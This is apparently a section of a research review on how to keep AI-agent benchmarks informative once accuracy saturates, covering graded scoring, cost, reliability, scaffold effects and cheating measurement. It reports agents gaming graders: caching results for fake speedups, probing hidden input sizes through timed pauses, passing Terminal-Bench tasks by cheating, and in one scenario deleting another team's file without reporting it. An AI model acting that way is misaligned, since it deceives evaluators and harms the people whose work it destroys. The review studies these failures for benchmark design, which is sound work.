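Dong and colleagues also rescored four other benchmarks that publish a measurement for each run. The table shows the tiers among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

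| Benchmark | Runs better than the reference | Official score | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit above the reference too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |

AlgoTune, a set of 154 numerical programs to speed up, gives weak support for graded scoring. The graded score added a tier, but the saturation index fell only slightly, from 0.63 under pass or fail to 0.58.

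Graded credit made the ranking on MLE-bench less clear. The benchmark's tasks come from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, and *MLE-bench* (2024) reports the share of attempts that would have won a medal. Each competition measures success differently, and medals make the results comparable. Medals already separated the top ten into four tiers, and few runs beat the gold-medal mark. Scoring the raw results let a few extreme values blur the ranking, and the index rose from 0.10 to 0.73.

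The METR tasks provide less evidence on this question. Few runs beat the human reference, and Dong and colleagues couldn't calculate credit above that level because METR had capped its published scores there.

SWE-fficiency has the most surprising result, because its official score is graded and still separated the models worst. The cause is the way it averages tasks. Ma and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the speedup ratios, which for N tasks is

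score = N / (1/SR₁ + 1/SR₂ + … + 1/SR_N)

where SR is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. A failed attempt counts as leaving the program unchanged, so its ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup, with a minimum of 0.001. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks and fails the last one, where the expert achieved a 1,000-fold speedup. Its score is 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33, so a single failure costs two-thirds of the score.

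Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that the ten worst of 498 tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum in the denominator across eight published submissions. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task made up 33.6%. When they raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, six of the eight submissions changed rank and Opus 4.5 fell from first to third. A score like the official one may suit users who can't tolerate severe failures, but it's a poor summary of how an agent does on most tasks.

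### The measurements that Terminal-Bench discards

A pass-or-fail benchmark can only be converted to graded scores if its tests measure a quantity. Dong and colleagues read the tests of all 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and found 18, about 20%, that compare a quantity with a threshold. They found none among 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified (a benchmark of desktop computer use) and 20 from τ²-bench. Because these samples are small, up to 10–15% of the tasks in each benchmark could still have such tests. Most software repairs either work or don't, so a graded score would need a different task, such as making the program faster.

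Dong and colleagues reran 13 of the 18 tasks, and the only change to the tests was that they now printed the quantity. They ran four models three times on each task in the same scaffold, 156 runs in all, for about $115. When scored by pass or fail, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied, and GPT-5.3-Codex was behind them.

The three tied models differed widely on some tasks. On one, which was to speed up a program for managing an investment portfolio, all nine of their runs passed, but Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9, against 1.3 for the other two, about the same as the reference solution. On another, which was to recover a neural network, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across all the tasks, 69% of passing runs beat the reference solution.

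The evidence for a new overall ranking is much weaker. A test on the measured quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass or fail separated three. The extra pair was Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.031), but that difference disappeared when Dong and colleagues compared only passing runs. With three attempts per task, the average over 13 tasks can remain uncertain even when the difference on one task is obvious.

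The printed quantities had another use. Two GPT-5.3-Codex runs had passed by cheating, and both stood out because of their unusual values.

### Acceptance, quality and cost

Dong and colleagues propose that benchmarks report three things that a single pass mark tends to merge or ignore:

- *Acceptance.* A strict check decides whether the result is valid at all. For a metal bracket, this might be whether it can carry the required load.
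- *Quality.* A graded score measures how good a valid result is. For the bracket, lighter is better.
- *Cost.* The benchmark records money, tokens, steps and time, and keeps them out of the quality score.

Other benchmarks already separate some of these measures. FrontierCode has blocking criteria for acceptance, and *SciVisAgentBench* reports completion rates separately from image quality. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a newer benchmark with 34 tasks of up to 20 hours each. The benchmark scores every attempt from 0 to 100%, averages five attempts, and lists cost and time separately.

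The quality score in this proposal still depends partly on acceptance, because an invalid attempt scores zero. An agent that passes half its tasks with a quality of 2 gets the same average as one that passes all of them with a quality of 1. Dong and colleagues therefore report the acceptance rate first and the average quality second.

Cost is kept separate from quality because combining them requires an exchange rate, and there is no obvious one. A test of a combined score on ALE-Bench varied how much quality had to improve to justify a given increase in cost. As this rate went from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs of models changed places. Among the newer models, the combined ranking had a negative correlation (−0.35) with the contest rating, so it mostly ranked them by how cheap they were.

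The approach suits tasks where someone can define both a firm check and a number to improve. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that written reports and similar work usually have neither.

### When a measured speedup is not real

Runtimes vary even when the same program runs twice on the same machine. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, checked four benchmarks of short Python functions. Each task came with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. The researchers ran both solutions 30 times on 1,538 tasks, and the second was significantly faster on only 94 of them (6.11%).

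They examined 308 of the other tasks by hand. In 99, the supposedly faster solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in one of these it had only reordered some conditions. In the remaining 209, the change should have helped, but the test inputs did not exercise it enough to show a difference. A better algorithm makes little difference on a list of four numbers, for example. Repeating the measurement reduces noise, but these tasks needed larger or more demanding inputs.

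The speedup from an expert's change can also depend on the machine. Chen and colleagues reran the experts' changes three times on each of four types of cloud computer. The changes met their benchmark's original criteria in every run for 411 of the 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, but for only 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf, two similar benchmarks. In SWE-Perf, the median change in runtime was 0.03%. The log-ratio would be almost meaningless on such tasks because it divides by the logarithm of the expert's speedup, which is close to zero. Dong and colleagues would exclude these tasks and measure the baseline, the reference and the agent's program on the same machine.

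An alternative is to replace the human reference with a physical limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) do this in *SOL-ExecBench* for 235 tasks in optimising programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. They calculate the shortest possible runtime from the amount of computation and data involved and the processor's maximum speeds. A score of 0.5 matches the baseline and a score of 1 reaches the limit. Agents could still tie at 1, but only if no further speedup were possible. Nvidia's own optimising agent had a median score of 0.732.

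The evaluation flagged 14.5% of that agent's submissions for reward hacking, meaning attempts to raise the score without making the program faster. Graded scores make this problem worse in one respect, because a fake speedup can be as large as the scoring rule allows, while a cheat on a pass-or-fail task gains only one pass.

An agent may also achieve a real speedup without fixing the bottleneck it was given. In *ISO-Bench*, Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) gave agents 54 tasks, each describing a bottleneck in software that runs language models. The agents matched or beat the human expert in 100 attempts, but in 15 of these they had changed unrelated code or made no relevant change. Nangia and colleagues call these "lucky wins" and don't count them as true successes. Excluding them is appropriate for judging whether an agent understood the bottleneck, but a user may be happy with a speedup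 from elsewhere if the program still works. The "lucky win" labels also rely on a language model's comparison of the agent's change with the expert's.

### HPCAgent-Bench

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that used speedup as its score from the start. Its 722 kernels are small, computation-heavy routines from scientific programs, machine learning and compiler tests. The agent has to make each kernel faster without changing its results.

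The grader first checks whether the kernel gives correct answers on inputs the agent has not seen. It then times the kernel on several inputs and compares it with the baseline. If the difference on an input isn't statistically significant, the speedup for that input counts as 1. The kernel's score is the geometric mean of its speedups, with no upper limit. The benchmark reports the share of kernels solved, the geometric mean speedup of the solved kernels, and the token cost as separate figures.

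This score is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the speedups, so it has the same basic form as Dong and colleagues' log-ratio. But it has no clip or expert reference, and it leaves out failed kernels, so an agent can score higher by failing a kernel. For example, an agent that solves two kernels with speedups of 10 and 1.6 has a mean of 4, while an agent that solves only the first, with the same speedup, has a mean of 10. For this reason, Budanaz and colleagues compare two setups only on the kernels that both solved.

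Several agents tried to exploit the grading. When Budanaz and colleagues deliberately kept the inputs fixed, one agent's kernel stored its earlier results and appeared to run 5,309 times as fast, compared with 20 times on new inputs. Another agent tried to infer the hidden input size from the reported speedup by submitting code that paused for a time that depended on the size. It gained nothing, because the final grading used different inputs. Automatic checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions for manual inspection.

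Graded scores also vary widely from run to run. One model attempted the same text-search kernel 20 times, with results ranging from about half the baseline's speed to 100 times as fast. With one attempt on each of 40 kernels, the benchmark can reliably detect only speed differences of about 1.3 to 2 times or more. Only six of 48 comparisons between setups, such as with and without an extra tool, showed a significant change in speed.

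Budanaz and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B. The models' programs were up to 5 times as fast as those from automatic parallelisation tools. Nobody has yet reported results for the leading proprietary models, so it is unknown whether the benchmark would distinguish between them.

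## Measuring agents on more than accuracy

Harder tasks and graded scores can both make the leading agents' scores differ again. Nadgir and colleagues instead kept CORE-Bench's accuracy score unchanged and measured other properties of the agents. They distinguish accuracy saturation from benchmark saturation. A benchmark is still useful if agents that solve the same share of tasks differ in consistency, cost or how they fail.

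This is partly true by definition, because Akhtar and colleagues' criterion for saturation applies to one kind of score at a time. In practice, though, agents that tie on accuracy might also tie on everything else. CORE-Bench v1.1 is a good place to check, because its best agent solved all 39 tasks and five others missed only one each.

### Consistency and confidence

Nadgir and colleagues measured four aspects of reliability:

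- *Outcome consistency* is how often repeated runs of the same task get the same verdict.
- *Resource consistency* is how similar the token use is from run to run.
- *Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate.
- *Discrimination* is whether an agent states more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that always states 93% confidence and succeeds 93% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong answers. An agent that states 40% for every right answer and 20% for every wrong one is badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, so a user would need to check only the answers marked 20%.

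The researchers ran Codex CLI five more times with each of five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. That makes 975 runs if every repetition covered all 39 tasks. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was. The agents passed 93% of the runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%.

Underconfidence alone would be fairly easy to correct, because a user could learn to read 32% as 93%. The bigger problem is that none of the five agents seemed to do better than guessing at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so a user who wants to find the wrong 7% has to check every answer. The agents reported less confidence when more shell commands had failed, but the number of failed commands didn't correlate with success. This makes sense for reproducing old research code, where errors are normal and a good agent fixes them.

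These agents fail so rarely that the evidence on discrimination is limited. A pass rate of 93% leaves about 14 failures in each agent's 195 runs. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with 50% meaning guessing. With so few failures, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and wider if the failures come from only a few tasks. An agent with a modest ability to recognise its mistakes could therefore look like one that guesses.

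The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, in both its verdicts and its token use. For verdicts, this is partly arithmetic. If an agent's average accuracy is a, the chance that two runs of the same task get the same verdict is at least

a² + (1 − a)²

At 97.4% accuracy, the minimum outcome consistency is about 95%. Agents near the accuracy ceiling can't differ much in consistency, so it is a poor way to separate them. The confidence results don't rank the agents either, but they reveal a weakness that accuracy alone would not show.

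None of the four measures covers changes between software versions, such as the Codex CLI update that lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy. For the reliability tests, Nadgir and colleagues kept GPT-5.1 on the older version and ran the other four models on the newer one. That is reasonable for studying each agent at its best, but users can't predict from repeated runs on a fixed version how the next update will affect an agent.

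### Cost in dollars and in tokens

Cost separated the leading agents better than accuracy did. Codex CLI solved 38 of the 39 tasks with either GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4, but it cost roughly 60% less with GPT-5.3-Codex. At equal accuracy, the cheaper agent is the better buy, and choosing it doesn't require deciding how much an extra solved task is worth.

Some of the saving may come from reasoning effort, because GPT-5.3-Codex ran at medium and GPT-5.4 at high. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks and probably cost less, compared with 38 tasks at high effort.

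Agents that use similar numbers of tokens can cost very different amounts to run. Nadgir and colleagues' token count includes repeated text, which is cheaper if the scaffold lets the provider store it, a practice called caching. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million new input tokens and a tenth of that for cached ones. An agent that reads a million tokens, 90% of them cached, costs $0.38, while one that reads the same amount without caching costs $2. CORE-Agent did no caching, while Codex CLI cached heavily with some models. Prices per token also differ between models.

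Someone choosing an agent will mostly care about its cost in dollars. Token counts are more useful for comparing results over time because they don't change when a provider cuts its prices, but they treat a token from a small, cheap model the same as one from a large, expensive model.

Average cost can also depend heavily on a few bad runs. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that average token use was higher than the median in 89 of 90 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In one combination, the 5% of runs that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of the total. Nadgir and colleagues compared costs on a single run of 39 tasks per agent, so one or two bad runs could have changed the 60% figure noticeably.

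### Equal scores, different failures

Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench v1.1 in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed between the two scaffolds on 12 of the 39 tasks. It solved 26 tasks in both scaffolds, six only in CORE-Agent, six only in OpenCode, and one in neither. If a user could pick the best of the three scaffolds for each task, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each solve all 39.

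Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds affect which tasks a model can solve. The 12 disagreements are weak evidence for this, because each scaffold had only one run. If an agent had an 82% chance of solving each task, two runs in the same scaffold would disagree on about 11 or 12 tasks. Real agents usually vary less, since they solve some tasks every time. Only repeated runs in both scaffolds could show how many of the disagreements are due to the scaffolds. The perfect combined score has the same weakness, because three attempts in one scaffold would also solve more tasks than a single attempt.

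The transcripts are better evidence. The researchers had a language model classify the causes of all 56 failures in ten runs of the benchmark:

| Cause of failure | Claude Code (78 attempts) | Codex CLI (78) | OpenCode (117) | CORE-Agent (117) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
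| Could not install needed software | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rounding or format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 |

OpenCode's agents mostly failed to finish, while CORE-Agent's usually finished with a wrong answer. This is partly because CORE-Agent had far more time per task, and partly because 19 of its 26 failures came from GPT-5.4, which worked badly in it.

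The scaffolds also led the same model to work differently. Opus 4.5 read 3% of its answers from images of plots when it ran in Claude Code, but 62% when it ran in CORE-Agent. Such answers were right 93% of the time when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent used a plot because it had abandoned the code.

Agents that diagnosed an error and made a targeted fix succeeded in 95.2% of cases, compared with 67.8% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was about the same (96% against 68%) on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, which suggests that it isn't just a result of agents rewriting code on harder tasks. Codex CLI used targeted fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent 49%. A developer can act on this result, for example by changing the scaffold's instructions to discourage rewrites, but can't tell what to improve from an accuracy of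 82.1% alone.

### Is the model or the scaffold to blame?

Zhang and colleagues studied the same question on a much larger scale in October 2026. They combined four general-purpose scaffolds with four models and ran each combination four times on up to six benchmarks. With some additional tests, this came to 52,168 runs.

Each agent received the usual task score and a separate valid completion rate, which is the share of runs that end normally and leave something the verifier can grade, whether or not it is correct. A low completion rate suggests problems such as crashes, timeouts or badly formed tool requests. If an agent completes its runs but scores badly, the problem is more likely to be in its planning or its actions.

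The table gives average task scores for two of the models. SWE-bench-45 consists of the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators expected to take a human at least an hour, and LOCA-Bench tests whether an agent can keep track of a very long history.

| Scaffold | DeepSeek V4 Flash, SWE-bench-45 | MiniMax M3, SWE-bench-45 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, LOCA-Bench | MiniMax M3, LOCA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
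| DeepAgents | 31.1 | 31.1 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| OpenCode | 32.2 | 62.8 | 31.0 | 21.0 |
| Pi CLI | 35.6 | 52.2 | 29.0 | 12.7 |
| Codex CLI | 36.1 | 30.6 | 50.7 | 87.0 |

On the software tasks, MiniMax M3 was about twice as successful in OpenCode as in Codex CLI, but on LOCA-Bench it was four times as successful in Codex CLI as in OpenCode. The scaffold made little difference to DeepSeek's results on the software tasks. DeepSeek's small lead over MiniMax in Codex CLI could be due to chance, but MiniMax's 31-point lead in OpenCode is too large to be explained by chance.

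To measure how well a particular model and scaffold work together, Zhang and colleagues calculate

Δ = v(m, h) − v(m) − v(h) + v

Here v(m, h) is the valid completion rate of model m in scaffold h, v(m) is the model's average over all scaffolds, v(h) is the scaffold's average over all models, and v is the overall average. A positive Δ means the combination finishes more runs than expected from the two averages. For Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI, Δ was −17.6 points on SWE-bench-45 and +14.4 on LOCA-Bench. Its average over all six benchmarks was +0.1, which doesn't show these large differences.

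Completing a run can also have little to do with doing the task well. Kimi K2.7's results on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several simulated days, are an extreme example:

| Scaffold | Valid completion rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi CLI | 99.3% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 |

The two scaffolds that almost always finished had by far the worst scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for runs where Kimi's reasoning included a plan to act but its response contained no action. This happened in 40.5% of runs in Pi CLI, 6.75% in Codex CLI and none in the other two scaffolds. But the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the other runs in the same scaffold, so this can't be the main reason for the low scores.

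The question in the study's subtitle is whether the model or the harness is to blame, and the results don't support blaming either one in general. It is unclear how much this applies to the strongest models, because Zhang and colleagues tried only models with downloadable weights in several scaffolds and ran GPT-5.5 only in Codex CLI. Liu and Han found little difference between scaffolds for Claude Opus 5.5, though only on software repairs.

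Gorinova and colleagues propose that leaderboards require each entry to state the model, the scaffold's version, the computing environment and the version of the tasks. They also want each entry to include at least one comparison that changes something other than the model. Stating these details takes almost no effort and would have made the Codex CLI version problem easier to notice. Running the comparison takes more work, but only it could show how much of a score depends on the scaffold.

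### Do agents save people time?

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment on whether an agent helps people reproduce research. They picked one published result from each of 20 papers, ten in machine learning and ten in social science. Five evaluators with master's degrees in data science each worked on ten papers, five with the agent and five without, for a total of 50 sessions. Two or three evaluators attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without.

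The agent was Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. Its instructions were to run the paper's own code, leave the scientific logic alone, and ask the human for help after two or three failed attempts at the same error. Evaluators working without it could search the web but couldn't use generative AI. Every session had a three-hour limit.

Some papers are harder than others and some evaluators are faster, so the researchers estimated the agent's effect with the model

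log(duration) = α + β × manual + paper effect + evaluator effect + error

where "manual" is 1 for sessions without the agent and 0 for sessions with it. The estimate of β was 0.7485, and e^0.7485 is 2.11, so manual sessions took 2.11 times as long. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.002), and the published standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8.

The true ratio may be higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the time limit and none of the agent sessions did. The evaluators may have saved even more of their own time, because in 19 of the 25 agent sessions the agent did all the work once they had started it, and they could have done something else. This also makes the experiment more a test of automation than of collaboration.

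The agent was most useful for routine technical work. Evaluators said it helped set up the software in all 25 sessions and run the code in 23. It at least partly overcame 112 of the 114 obstacles the researchers counted in its sessions, while people working alone left 11 of 60 unresolved. The agent also ran into some obstacles that a person would not have had, such as web pages it couldn't read properly.

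The experiment has several important limits:

- The evaluators were authors of the study and knew when they were using the agent. They may have expected it to help, and worked differently as a result.
- Nobody checked the answers against an independently verified result. At least one attempt matched the published value for 18 of the 20 papers, but the study doesn't establish whether working with the agent made people more or less accurate.
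- The agent had the paper and the result it was supposed to reproduce. Shortcuts are a known problem on CORE-Bench, and a match with a known value is weaker evidence than a match with a hidden one.
- The machine learning papers had all won awards, and the researchers chose only papers whose code they expected to run in under 45 minutes. Messier projects could give a different result.
- Reproducing a paper by hand also teaches the researcher how its code and data work, and the experiment didn't measure that benefit.

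A speedup of about two is plausible for work of this kind, but results from five evaluators are weak evidence about researchers in general. They also aren't evidence that CORE-Bench can still separate agents, because the experiment used different papers and only one agent. The experiment measured usefulness, which can't be determined by ranking agents.

### How often agents cheat

Accuracy also doesn't measure how an agent gets its results. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has results for 20 models. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

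Agents differ greatly in how often they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

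If two agents finished that task, a verifier that checked only the amount of free space would pass both, even if one had deleted a colleague's work.

The cheating test separates the best models from the worst, but it is near saturation at the top, where rates are too close to zero to rank the models reliably. Four OpenAI models have the lowest rates, and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% is practically the same as Astra's 0.8%. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so even its gap to first place is borderline.

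Gray Swan's rates also depend on its scenarios. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied teams of agents that could see each other's submissions. When the shared record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A model that rarely cheats alone may therefore cheat much more often in a group, so a single percentage does not measure a fixed trait of the model.

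Cheating is also difficult to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search transcripts for actions that break the rules or go beyond the task. Because the model may miss some cases, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead builds known loopholes into Terminal-Bench tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes detection more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

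Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a potential conflict of interest. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

### Objections to using many measures

The more measures a benchmark reports, the easier it is for every developer to claim a lead on one of them. If five agents are equally good and a benchmark reports six unrelated measures, each agent has a 74% chance of coming first on at least one by luck alone. Its developer could then advertise that measure and leave out the others.

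Different agents can also lead on different measures because they have different strengths. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheat least on Gray Swan's tracker, but Google's newest models are among the best at resisting prompt injection, malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. A company whose agents read email from strangers might reasonably give more weight to resisting prompt injection. To guard against selective reporting, benchmark developers should choose the measures before running any agents and publish all the results, as Gray Swan does for its own tests, rather than go back to measuring accuracy alone.

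Small samples are a more serious problem. They can limit these extra measures just as they limit accuracy, though not all measures equally. Every run gives a cost, so a few dozen runs can reveal a large difference in cost unless a few extreme runs dominate the average. Calibration, discrimination and cheating rates depend on rare events, which become rarer as agents improve. If the true cheating rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were 0.8% and 1.1%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 16,000 independent runs of each model.

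Nadgir and colleagues agree that measuring more than accuracy mattered before accuracy saturated, but say that saturation makes it more urgent. Saturation does make costs easier to compare, because the leading agents solve nearly the same tasks. But it also leaves less room for agents to differ in consistency. An agent with 60% accuracy can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 52% to 100%, while one with 97% accuracy must be above 94%. Benchmark developers who wait for accuracy to level off before running agents repeatedly will miss the period when consistency can differ most.
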